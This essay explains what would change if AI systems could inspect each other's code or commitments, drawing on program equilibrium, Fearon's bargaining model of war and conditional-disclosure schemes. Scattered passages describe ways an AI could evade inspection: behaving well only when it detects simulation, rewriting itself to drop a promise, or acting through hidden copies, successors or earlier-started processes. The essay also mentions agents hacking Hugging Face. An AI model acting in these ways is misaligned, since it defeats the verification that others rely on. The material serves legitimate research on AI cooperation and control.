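# What would change if advanced AI systems could inspect one another

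## What does it mean for AI systems to inspect each other?

Mutual inspectability is the ability of two or more AI systems to examine each other's code, learned parameters, reasoning or commitments before or while they deal with one another. It matters for a future in which AI systems bargain and compete on behalf of different owners, because people and states have nothing like it. A negotiator, for example, cannot directly examine her counterpart's thoughts. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that humans rely on partial evidence such as tone of voice and facial expression. Where that evidence falls short, they use contracts, treaties and audits.

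A computer can execute a program as a list of instructions, and it can also read the same program as text and compare it with other texts. John von Neumann described this double role in the 1940s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from it. An AI system that could read its counterpart in this way might be able to check things that human negotiators have to take on trust.

### What there is to read, and what one wants to know

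"Inspection" covers several activities. One system might read another's source code, the text that programmers wrote. A neural network's source code reveals fairly little, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set during training, so a serious inspection would include them too. An inspector might also read the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that many current systems write while working on a problem. Without access to any of this, an outsider can still ask a system test questions and study the answers. A system could also keep a public record of its commitments, which others could consult without learning anything about its internal workings.

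The inspecting party wants to know how capable the other system is, what it is trying to achieve, what it has already promised to third parties, and what its decision rule is, meaning what it will do in each situation that might come up. Reading the material does not guarantee an answer to any of these questions. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early paper on programs that read each other, noted that players who know each other's algorithms cannot necessarily forecast each other's moves. Leskelä similarly argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an observer may be able to interpret a modern system's decisions in general but still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation.

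Reading an AI system's reasoning traces is a useful but limited way to inspect it. Levine reports that when AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. He adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Inspection can also be one-way. A company might study a rival's published model weights while keeping its own weights secret. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically by giving each player a separate description of what its program can learn about the other. One player may then see everything while the other sees nothing, and either may get only a partial view.

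### A game in which reading changes the outcome

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two accomplices under arrest, but Tennenholtz has a version that suits software better. Two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Say that access to the other's disk is worth 3 to each of them, and that opening one's own costs 1. The payoffs then look like this, with the row player's first:

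| | Other cooperates (shares) | Other defects (refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other programmer shares, refusing brings 3 and sharing brings 2. If the other refuses, refusing brings 0 and sharing brings −1. Refusing, or defecting, is better whatever the other does, so it strictly dominates sharing, or cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. So both programmers get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if they both shared.

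The players can get stuck there even if they know very little about each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs. Telling them more about each other's wishes or resources would not help.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's text as input and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is the same as itself and defects otherwise.

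Suppose both players submit that program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the other player's program defects. She then gets 0 if her program defects or −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. She can't get the payoff of 3 that made defection tempting, because that requires a partner who cooperates while she defects, and this partner cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players play the game only once and no court enforces an agreement. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

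The dominance argument no longer settles the matter, even though the table is the same as before. That argument compares two acts while holding the other side's act fixed, but in a program game the other side's act depends on the text that one submits. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, remark that game theorists developed concepts like Nash equilibrium without mutual transparency in mind, and that these concepts may therefore matter less for AI agents that can read each other's source code. Tennenholtz still uses Nash equilibrium, but he applies it to the choice of programs instead of the choice of acts.

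Howard, who had described the same code-comparing program under the name MIRROR, pointed out that a few extra spaces in one line are enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that earlier researchers considered the test too fragile for practical use. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for this particular game. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still recognise each other, which also answers the objection that two players with the same program are really a single player. Later designs simulate the other program or try to prove what it will do, instead of comparing texts.

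Howard's paper also describes a case of one-way inspection. A program on a fast computer always has time to work out what a slower program will do against it, and then plays the same move. The slow program can't predict the fast one in this way, but its author knows the fast program's rule. With the payoffs above, the slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it should cooperate. Neither program loses from the asymmetry in that single encounter. In a mixed population, though, Howard found that the fast programs do best, because every slow program cooperates with them, while slow programs of different types defect against each other.

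### Commitments, and what they can achieve

The code-comparing program works because it binds its owner. A credible commitment binds one's future actions in a way that others have good reason to believe. In the textbook example, two drivers race towards each other in a game of chicken, and one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window. In a conditional commitment, what one party is bound to do depends on what the other does or has committed to. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives everyday examples, such as a shop that promises to match any competitor's price, or a legal contract that each side honours on condition that the other does. It also describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire one, neither gains by switching, for the same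 reason as with the two matching programs.

Conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment (the wording of the advertisement) but not on the resulting act (the price). A program that takes the other program's text as its input has this form, provided it always finishes and returns an answer.

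Folk theorems describe which outcomes such commitments can sustain. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it, possibly by randomising, and each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her to if they tried to minimise her payoff. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version for two players who can also coordinate their randomising and can choose not to commit. In the game above, a player can always get at least 0 by defecting, so the theorem allows every feasible deal that gives both players 0 or more. These deals include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and one in which the second player always cooperates while the first defects six times in ten, which gives the first player 2.6 on average and the second 0.2. The second player has no reason to deviate, because the first player's program would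 answer any deviation with defection and leave her with at most 0. Program games can therefore make good outcomes stable, but they don't ensure that players reach them, and they can make some quite unfair outcomes stable too.

A deal can fail because the parties cannot commit to it, but it can also fail because of private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength, costs or aims and the other does not. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves no private information, so it illustrates commitment problems clearly but is a poor guide to bargaining in general. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats understanding, communication and commitment as separate needs, and its example of pandemic preparedness shows why. Governments may have to be candid about whether an outbreak exists or how good their hospitals are, which is a problem of private information.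 They may also have to keep an agreement to share supplies when a crisis gives them strong reasons to break it, and candour about their hospitals does not solve that problem. Inspection could conceivably help with both, but it would have to reveal facts about a system's situation and abilities in the first case and its decision rule in the second.

### Where the idea came from, and why it fell out of step with the technology

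The idea of programs inspecting each other is older than any AI system it might apply to. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, and so should both cooperate. Howard found the argument strange and wanted a version without the unclear philosophy, so he replaced the players with computer programs. Following a suggestion from the economist Ken Binmore, he studied players who carry their code on their foreheads, where others can read it. He wrote MIRROR, a 37-line BASIC program that can tell whether another program is identical to itself and cooperates only with its copies. In an imaginary tournament with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, five copies of MIRROR score 13 points each, while five programs that always defect score 9 each. As the paper went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached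 the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

Tennenholtz turned the trick into a general theory in 2004. He was thinking of the internet economy, where software such as eBay's bidding agents already acted for users. Kalai and colleagues were thinking mainly of human institutions. Critch and colleagues, who care about both, named the field open-source game theory.

The idea of AI systems inspecting each other also seemed natural to people who worried about advanced AI. According to Leskelä, early discussions of AI safety often assumed that powerful systems would grow out of a theory of the basic principles of intelligence. Such systems might have compact designs and explicitly written goals that another system of similar intelligence could read. People came to describe this as AIs "checking each other's source code", and some writers also imagined two systems merging their goals into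 one.

Researchers have produced capable AI systems by training large networks in increasingly rich environments, without much insight into how the resulting systems work. Leskelä argues that if this continues, advanced systems may be about as opaque to each other as human brains are, and possibly more so, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to reading one another. She doubts that a large advantage in intelligence would solve the problem by itself. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons and still mostly can't explain how it works.

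The code-comparing program also works poorly here. Systems from two different companies would never match. Even two copies of one model would not match if different owners gave them different instructions, because Howard counted any stored data that a program uses as part of the program.

None of this rules the idea out. Leskelä thinks very capable systems might come to understand intelligence better than human researchers do and rebuild themselves in a more readable form, especially if readable systems get better deals. But the mathematics does not show that they can, because Tennenholtz's model has one shared computer that runs exactly the files the players submit, and those files are short programs without loops. Outside the model, two questions remain. The first is what inspection would change: which conflicts it would prevent, which threats it would make possible, and whether AI systems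 would want to be readable. The second is whether inspection is possible, which depends on whether a system can know that the code it read is the code that runs, and whether it can tell from that code what the other system will do.

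## Would inspection prevent conflicts that come from private information?

A war destroys things that both sides would rather keep. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could settle on those terms without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why two sensible governments would fail to find a settlement that both prefer. He sets aside cases where leaders act irrationally or let others bear the costs.

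In his example, two states can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The deals between those two numbers form the bargaining range. It is as wide as the combined cost of the war, so it exists whenever fighting costs something, provided the states can divide the prize and their leaders don't enjoy gambling.

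Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a deal in this range. The first is a commitment problem, where one state can't trust the other to keep the deal. The second is private information.

Suppose each state is sure that it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. They can't both be right, though, and a rational leader would realise that the other side may know something he doesn't. If the two sides pooled their information, they would reach a shared estimate and could find a deal. A lack of information therefore doesn't fully explain a war unless we also know why the two sides don't share what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons to mislead each other. A state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may also hide real strengths, because an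 enemy who knew about them could prepare.

On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin expected Russia to say this whether or not it was true. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence and would have accepted a compromise. Japan might have won concessions by showing the Russians how strong it was, but Fearon considers it unthinkable that it would have revealed such secrets.

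In Fearon's model, an announcement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice generally doesn't change what the other side demands, because every state would announce whatever got it the best response. Actions such as mobilising troops can be convincing, but partly because they make war more likely. Inspection might give AI systems evidence of strength that is hard to fake and doesn't make war more likely, which the diplomats of 1914 lacked.

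### A worked example

In a small version of Fearon's bargaining model, a proposer offers the other side a share of a prize worth 1, and the other side either accepts or fights. The other side wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and only it knows which it is. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.2 to a weak side and 0.6 to a strong one, so these are the lowest offers they will accept.

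| | Other side is weak | Other side is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Other side's value of war** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Proposer's value of war** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Proposer's payoff from offering 0.2** | 0.8 | 0.2 (war) |
| **Proposer's payoff from offering 0.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Offering 0.6 is safe and leaves the proposer with 0.4. If q is the probability that the other side is strong, offering 0.2 gives the proposer 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q on average, or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 2/3. When q is one half, for instance, the low offer yields an average of 0.5, so a rational proposer makes it despite an even chance of war.

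Whether war then breaks out depends on which type the proposer happens to face. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues more generally that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

Now suppose that a strong side can prove its strength. The proposer offers 0.6 and the strong side accepts, which avoids a war that would have wasted 0.2. The proposer gets this entire saving, since its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The strong side gets 0.6, the same as it would have gotten from war, so it is indifferent to being inspected. If opening its code lowers its payoff by even 0.01, it prefers to stay silent and fight.

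Inspection can also hurt a weak side when there is no war to prevent. If q is above 2/3, the proposer offers 0.6 to everyone, so war doesn't happen. An inspection would reduce a weak side's share from 0.6 to 0.2 and give the difference to the proposer.

The proposer could overcome the strong side's reluctance by sharing the saving, but this requires a binding promise as well as inspection of the strong side's army. If the proposer promised 0.7 to any side that proved its strength, a strong side would gain 0.1 by disclosing, minus any losses from disclosure. Without a binding promise, though, the proposer would do better by offering only 0.6 once it had seen the proof.

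### When inspectors learn too much

Inspection can also reveal information that the inspected party needs to keep secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country of unknown strength that also has a weak point in one of two places. A second country makes it an offer and can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. The second country would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't try a sneak attack when both places are equally likely. But inspectors who come to measure the army would also learn where the weak point is.

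Suppose that after a correct attack the attacker gains 0.05 and the victim loses 0.15, while after a wrong one the attacker loses 0.1. An attacker striking blindly then loses 0.025 on average, but one striking after an inspection always gains 0.05. A strong country that let inspectors in would end up with 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from war, compared with 0.6 without an inspection. Even a guaranteed offer of 0.7 would leave it with only 0.55 after the attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the proposer makes the low offer that leads to war if it thinks the country is unlikely enough to be strong.

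In many settings, being able to prove private information leads everyone to disclose it, a process called unraveling, but DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling fails here. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that it would work again if the country could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point, but that limiting disclosure this way may be difficult.

The remedy that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose is conditional disclosure, which means revealing information only to a party that has bound itself in how it will use it. The players act through commitment devices that can read one another, like the programs in a program game. It works as follows:

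1. Each player learns its own type (in the example, its strength and the location of its weak point) and submits a device. The device determines to whom the player discloses its type and what the player then does.
2. Each device checks the other devices against a prescribed set. It discloses its owner's type to every player whose device matches, and to nobody else.
3. If all the devices match, every player knows every type, and they all carry out the agreed plan. In the example, this is a split that depends on the country's true strength, with no sneak attack.
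4. If one player has submitted a different device, the others still disclose to each other. They then hold the deviator to the lowest payoff they can, and the deviator learns nothing about them.

The devices check what the other devices are rather than what they will do, which avoids the circularity of the two shops' promises to undercut each other.

Suppose the other country has a 1/4 chance of being strong, and the agreed plan gives it 0.2 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. The proposer then gets 0.675 on average, slightly more than the 0.65 it could expect from gambling on the low offer. If the proposer submits a different device, the other country discloses nothing and fights, which leaves the proposer with 0.5 on average. The proposer can't make up the loss with a sneak attack because it doesn't know where to strike. A device that disclosed first and checked afterwards would have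 revealed the location. DiGiovanni and Clifton find this flaw in an earlier design by Peters and Szentes, where devices disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punishing player open to exploitation.

Their theorem applies to any payoffs that the players could produce if they all knew each other's types, randomising where necessary. Such devices can sustain these payoffs in equilibrium exactly when each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as the others could limit it to while it doesn't know their types. The payoffs that qualify include those from outcomes in which nothing is wasted, such as peace in the example. Like the folk theorems for program games, the theorem doesn't determine which of the possible deals the players will reach.

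Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types. That theorem also requires incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain by claiming to be a different type. The plan above doesn't meet this condition, because a weak country could get 0.7 instead of 0.2 by claiming to be strong. Without proof, any plan that always avoids war has to give both types the same share on average. That share must be at least 0.6, or a strong country would fight, so the proposer gets at most 0.4. But the proposer can get 0.5 by fighting both types. So at these odds, conditional commitments alone can't guarantee peace, but they can if the players can also prove their types.

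### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose a false type and that all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Two AI systems from different developers would need a way to prove facts about themselves, and they might not start with the same beliefs.

The players also have to coordinate on one set of devices. Two devices that behave identically but differ in form will punish each other, the weakness Howard found in his code-comparing program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a second version from programs that simulate one another. With a small probability ε, such a program discloses and cooperates unconditionally, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. Otherwise it cooperates if it finds that the others disclose and cooperate. This means a cheater sometimes goes unpunished, but its expected gain is at most (1 −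 ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%. The programs no longer have to be identical, but they still have to aim for the same outcome, and several outcomes may seem fair.

Both versions use a random signal that all players can observe. To agree on a lottery, players could use any natural source of shared randomness. The simulating programs need a more elaborate signal, because it has to make them stop at the same moment without revealing how deep each one is in the chain of simulations. A program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

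DiGiovanni and Clifton also acknowledge that checking a commitment may expose the private information the commitment is supposed to protect. The other side has to read the code to verify the commitment, and the private information may be in the same code. They suggest that a designer might keep the two in separate modules, but note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights. They also suggest letting copies of the systems read the code inside a sealed environment.

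### Inspecting and then forgetting

In this scheme, each AI system puts a copy of itself in the box. The copies read each other's complete code, work out what the commitment devices prescribe, and report only that to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that another system's device keeps private, the box deletes its contents. The systems and their copies make all the decisions, so they don't need a mediator.

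Human inspectors can't forget on command, so their side could later use what they learned against the country they inspected. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what players would gain from a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that they have taken it. In one example, two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect all the weapons at the other's base. The generals agree on the outcome the war would have had and then forget what they saw, so neither can use the visit to plan an attack. AI systems could get the same effect by negotiating inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, which would then delete the negotiation. This would protect the secrets, but it wouldn't make either government honour the agreement.

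*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out a commercial version. An inventor has to show an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In their model, an inventor without protection reveals nothing. With protection, the two sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent explains everything. If the agents agree on a deal, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets paid. If they don't, the environment deletes the session.

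The model assumes that the agents split the gains from trade evenly. If an invention is worth 0.5 with the investor's help and 0.2 without it, the price is 0.35 and each side gains 0.15. The inventor therefore has a good reason to disclose, unlike the strong side in the worked example, which got none of the saving. This difference comes from the assumed bargaining rule, not the hardware.

The hardware can also fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among environments from several providers, so that no single provider can steal it. Suppose that three providers would have to collude, and that each has an even chance of being caught, so all three escape detection one time in eight. Each provider then has a 1/8 chance of getting a third of the secret's value and a 7/8 chance of paying a penalty, so theft is worthwhile only if the secret is worth more than 21 times the penalty.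 That limit might be high enough to protect most inventions, but knowledge of a major power's weak point could easily be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay. In the model, the owner of a secret above the limit discloses only part of it, which doesn't help if the secret is a single location.

Cryptography might offer another way to show strength while hiding weakness. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues doubt that such proofs could replace a full inspection, because whoever relies on the proof has to know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift but checks only lifting capacity and fuel consumption may end up with an elephant. The proven fact can also help a rival. During the Second World War, confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

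Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models would use a protected environment. Ten models played a seller answering a buyer's question about an invention, and one of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that there was no protected environment and 0.45 when they were told there was one. When a software tool also confirmed this, the average rose only to 0.47. When the tool reported a failed check, the average fell to 0.09.

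All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful check varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tested confidential negotiation in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

The selling experiment had no protected environment, and the tool's confirmation was fake, so a model that distrusted the confirmation was not making a mistake. The measure is also indirect, since a model might hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Still, the results suggest that a secure place to negotiate won't be enough if the negotiators can't tell that it is secure. A language model can judge this only from the text it is given, which is easy to forge.

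### Facts that inspection may not reach

The schemes described so far mostly concern AI systems dealing with each other. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that failures of information are especially likely between AI systems and humans. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do, and a score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chance of winning a war. They also understand little about how a trained system makes decisions, and it may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Inspection could help with these problems, and Goldstein recommends better tests of capabilities and more research on how AI systems work internally.

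Inspection would do less about some of Goldstein's other reasons for expecting conflict. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from, and nobody knows how well weapons designed for one kind of opponent would work against the other. Goldstein accepts that both sides might share this uncertainty and so not disagree, but he expects them to analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects humans to be overconfident, since many assume that AI systems will always be docile.

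Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational parties with the same information will reach the same estimate. On this view, if parties with the same information still disagree, the cause is some limit on their reasoning, which more inspection won't remove. Two AI systems with similar designs might therefore benefit more from inspection than a human government and an AI system would, and the government also can't put a copy of itself in a sealed environment for inspection.

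Even AI systems may be unable to show each other the private information that could lead them into conflict. Clifton imagines complex AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of their behaviour in various situations. Others might also struggle to verify that a civilisation had disclosed its real private information. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings. They could try to build more transparent successors, but this might take time and leave them at a serious disadvantage in the meantime.

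Clifton infers from the theorem that agents who don't disclose conditionally must be unable to. This is a little too strong, since Clifton's list of the causes of conflict includes agents missing a good equilibrium that is available to them. But whether agents can disclose what matters is still a serious worry. In the worked example, the strong side only had to prove a single number, its 0.7 chance of winning. A real system's code and weights don't contain such a number. The inspecting side would have to estimate it from both sides' weapons, plans and abilities.

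## Would inspection let systems make promises that bind?

Two sides can know everything that matters about each other and still go to war, because of the commitment problems that Fearon describes. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that private information explains some wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, although the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Powell adds that Britain became surer that it would have to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. To prevent wars like these, AI systems would have to show each other how strong they are and that they will keep their promises.

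### Deals that neither side can trust

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once is dead and can't retaliate.

States face the same problem if striking first gives them a large enough advantage. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Striking first is then worth 0.55, so each state will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.55, and the two shares would have to total 1.1. Yet both would prefer half the prize to attacking at the same moment, which is worth only 0.4 to each. In general, no division is safe if attacking instead of defending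 raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here it raises the chance by 0.3, from 0.35 to 0.65, and the combined costs are 0.2.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then and began to worry about it only late in the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages more often leave fewer acceptable deals, which makes other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

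An indivisible prize can also lead to war, as in Clifton's example of a holy site that two countries both want. Fearon treated such cases as a separate cause of war, though not a very convincing one. Powell argues that they are commitment problems, because the two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. If the odds are even and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each country and war only 0.4. But the country that loses the toss has nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it fights. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

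### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon thinks preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to become weaker, is more common than pre-emption. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Suppose A and B are dividing two prizes, one now and one later, each worth 1. The winner of a war now would take both. A would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later, because B is growing stronger. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a war now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B.

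If A waits, it can get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting over the second prize, so B will offer it no more than that. Even if B gives up the whole first prize to keep the peace, A gets only 1.2 in total, so it attacks. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear a later attack.

| | A now | A later | A in total | B in total |
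|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War now** | – | – | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| **Peace without promises** | at most 1 | 0.2 | at most 1.2 | at least 0.8 |
| **Peace with a binding promise** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would do better than war if B gave A 0.9 now and bound itself to give A 0.5 later. Without the binding, B would gain 0.3 by giving A only 0.2 later, and A could do no better than accept it. Only B has to bind itself, since A already prefers the deal's total of 1.4 to the 1.3 it would get from war. One-way inspection would therefore be enough here, as long as it let A verify B's promise.

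The example relies on Fearon's assumption that the rising side sets the later terms. If A could set them, it might get up to 0.4 later, because B would get only 0.6 from a late war. Peace would then be worth as much as 1.4 to A, and A wouldn't need a promise. Powell's condition for war allows for this possibility: he shows that war is unavoidable when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Here, that happens if A's later chance of winning falls below 0.2.

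Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emption, since a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny Finnish islands, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

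B could also prevent the war by giving away some of its future strength. If A's later chance of winning were 0.4 instead of 0.3, peace would be worth as much to A as war even without a promise, and B would end up with 0.7. Fearon gives a similar interpretation of the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. An AI system might similarly hand over computing hardware, which its rival could count without reading any code.

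### What an inspector would have to establish

If B is an AI system and doesn't want to give away its strength, it might let A read its code. A would then have to find the promise in B's decision rule, since a statement in B's files proves little if B's decisions don't depend on it. A would also have to check that nothing else in B overrides the promise. Building B out of separate modules that A can examine one at a time might make this easier, but Leskelä doubts it would be enough, because a capable agent could use trustworthy-looking modules in underhand ways.

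Even a correct reading shows only what B's rule is at the time of the reading. In a program game, the programs act as soon as they have read each other. Here, B doesn't have to keep its promise until the second period, so it has time to rewrite itself first. If B wants as much of the prize as possible and the promise is an extra rule on top of that goal, B gains 0.3 by deleting the rule before it applies. So A has to understand how B decides what to change about itself, as well as how B divides prizes. The promise would be safer if B valued keeping it for its own sake, because B would then have a reason to preserve the rule. But B's owner may not share that value and could retrain B.

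B could also keep its promise while another system defeats the promise's purpose. B might have a copy on another machine that never made the promise, or it might build a successor without the promise and transfer its resources to it. Leskelä describes a related loophole. Even if inspectors could thoroughly examine an agent that had rebuilt itself to be readable, they would need considerable resources to rule out that it had secretly changed something in its environment beforehand. A separate process that the agent started earlier needn't appear anywhere in its code.

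Repeated inspections would help only if A discovered a breach in time. As B grows, A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 towards 0.3. A can enforce the promised share of 0.5 by threatening war only while that chance is at least 0.6. If A discovers the breach after that, it has to settle for less than B promised.

The people behind an AI system may also have commitment problems. Powell describes a ruling faction that goes to war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the faction gets everything its country has, but only while it rules, and has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace. The country would win a war with probability 0.7, the war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in power to 0.9. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57, to the faction. Peace is worth at most 0.5, even if the other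 country concedes the entire prize. The opposition would gain by promising the faction a share after a change of government, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise. Inspecting the country's AI negotiator wouldn't solve this, because the missing promise is between two groups of people.

### Conditional promises and binding lotteries

If AI systems could make lasting promises, they could avoid all three kinds of war. Clifton bases this claim on the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which applies when the parties have no private information and can randomise together.

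In the first-strike example, each side could submit a program that doesn't attack if the other side's program contains the same commitment. Each would then get 0.5. In the preventive case, B's program would give A its 0.5 later if A doesn't attack now. The two countries that want the holy site could add a coin toss that both can observe and neither can rig. Each program would give up the site if its side lost. The loser would have to stay bound for as long as the site is worth fighting over, which might be a very long time.

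Two systems that could bind themselves not to attack each other also wouldn't need to keep paying for deterrence. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

Systems that can't read each other might jointly build a much more capable system to check their promises. Leskelä suggests that this arbitrator needn't punish anyone, and that if several systems of similar ability built it, none could easily bias it in secret. It would probably have to study each system's history and small inconsistencies in behaviour, as well as its internal structure. But it would also have to remain much more capable than the systems it checks, and the gains from better promises might not justify the resources this would take.

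Leskelä also considers having each side train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. This might make the delegate's aims clear, but a more general system would probably still have to carry out the agreement, and its aims could be as opaque as before.

### Merging two goals into one

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more radical solution, in which two AI systems build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their assets to it. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system values it.) The founders would have to verify the new system only while building it. When two companies merge, they avoid some of the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but the owners then have to keep everyone in a larger company working towards the owners' goals.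 Dai suggested that the AI systems could avoid this problem too. Clifton calls a similar arrangement a "value handshake", in which the two sides build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty.

In the preventive example, a merger would leave no separate B that could grow stronger and change the terms. Either founder might still cheat by withholding its assets. To guard against this, the founders could design the new system to act entirely for A if B withholds its assets, and entirely for B if A does. Then neither would lose by going first, although each might still hide assets that the other doesn't know about.

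Dai thought minds that can't merge might instead modify themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party verifying the change. But he noted that this could stop working once only two groups were left, since there would be no third party.

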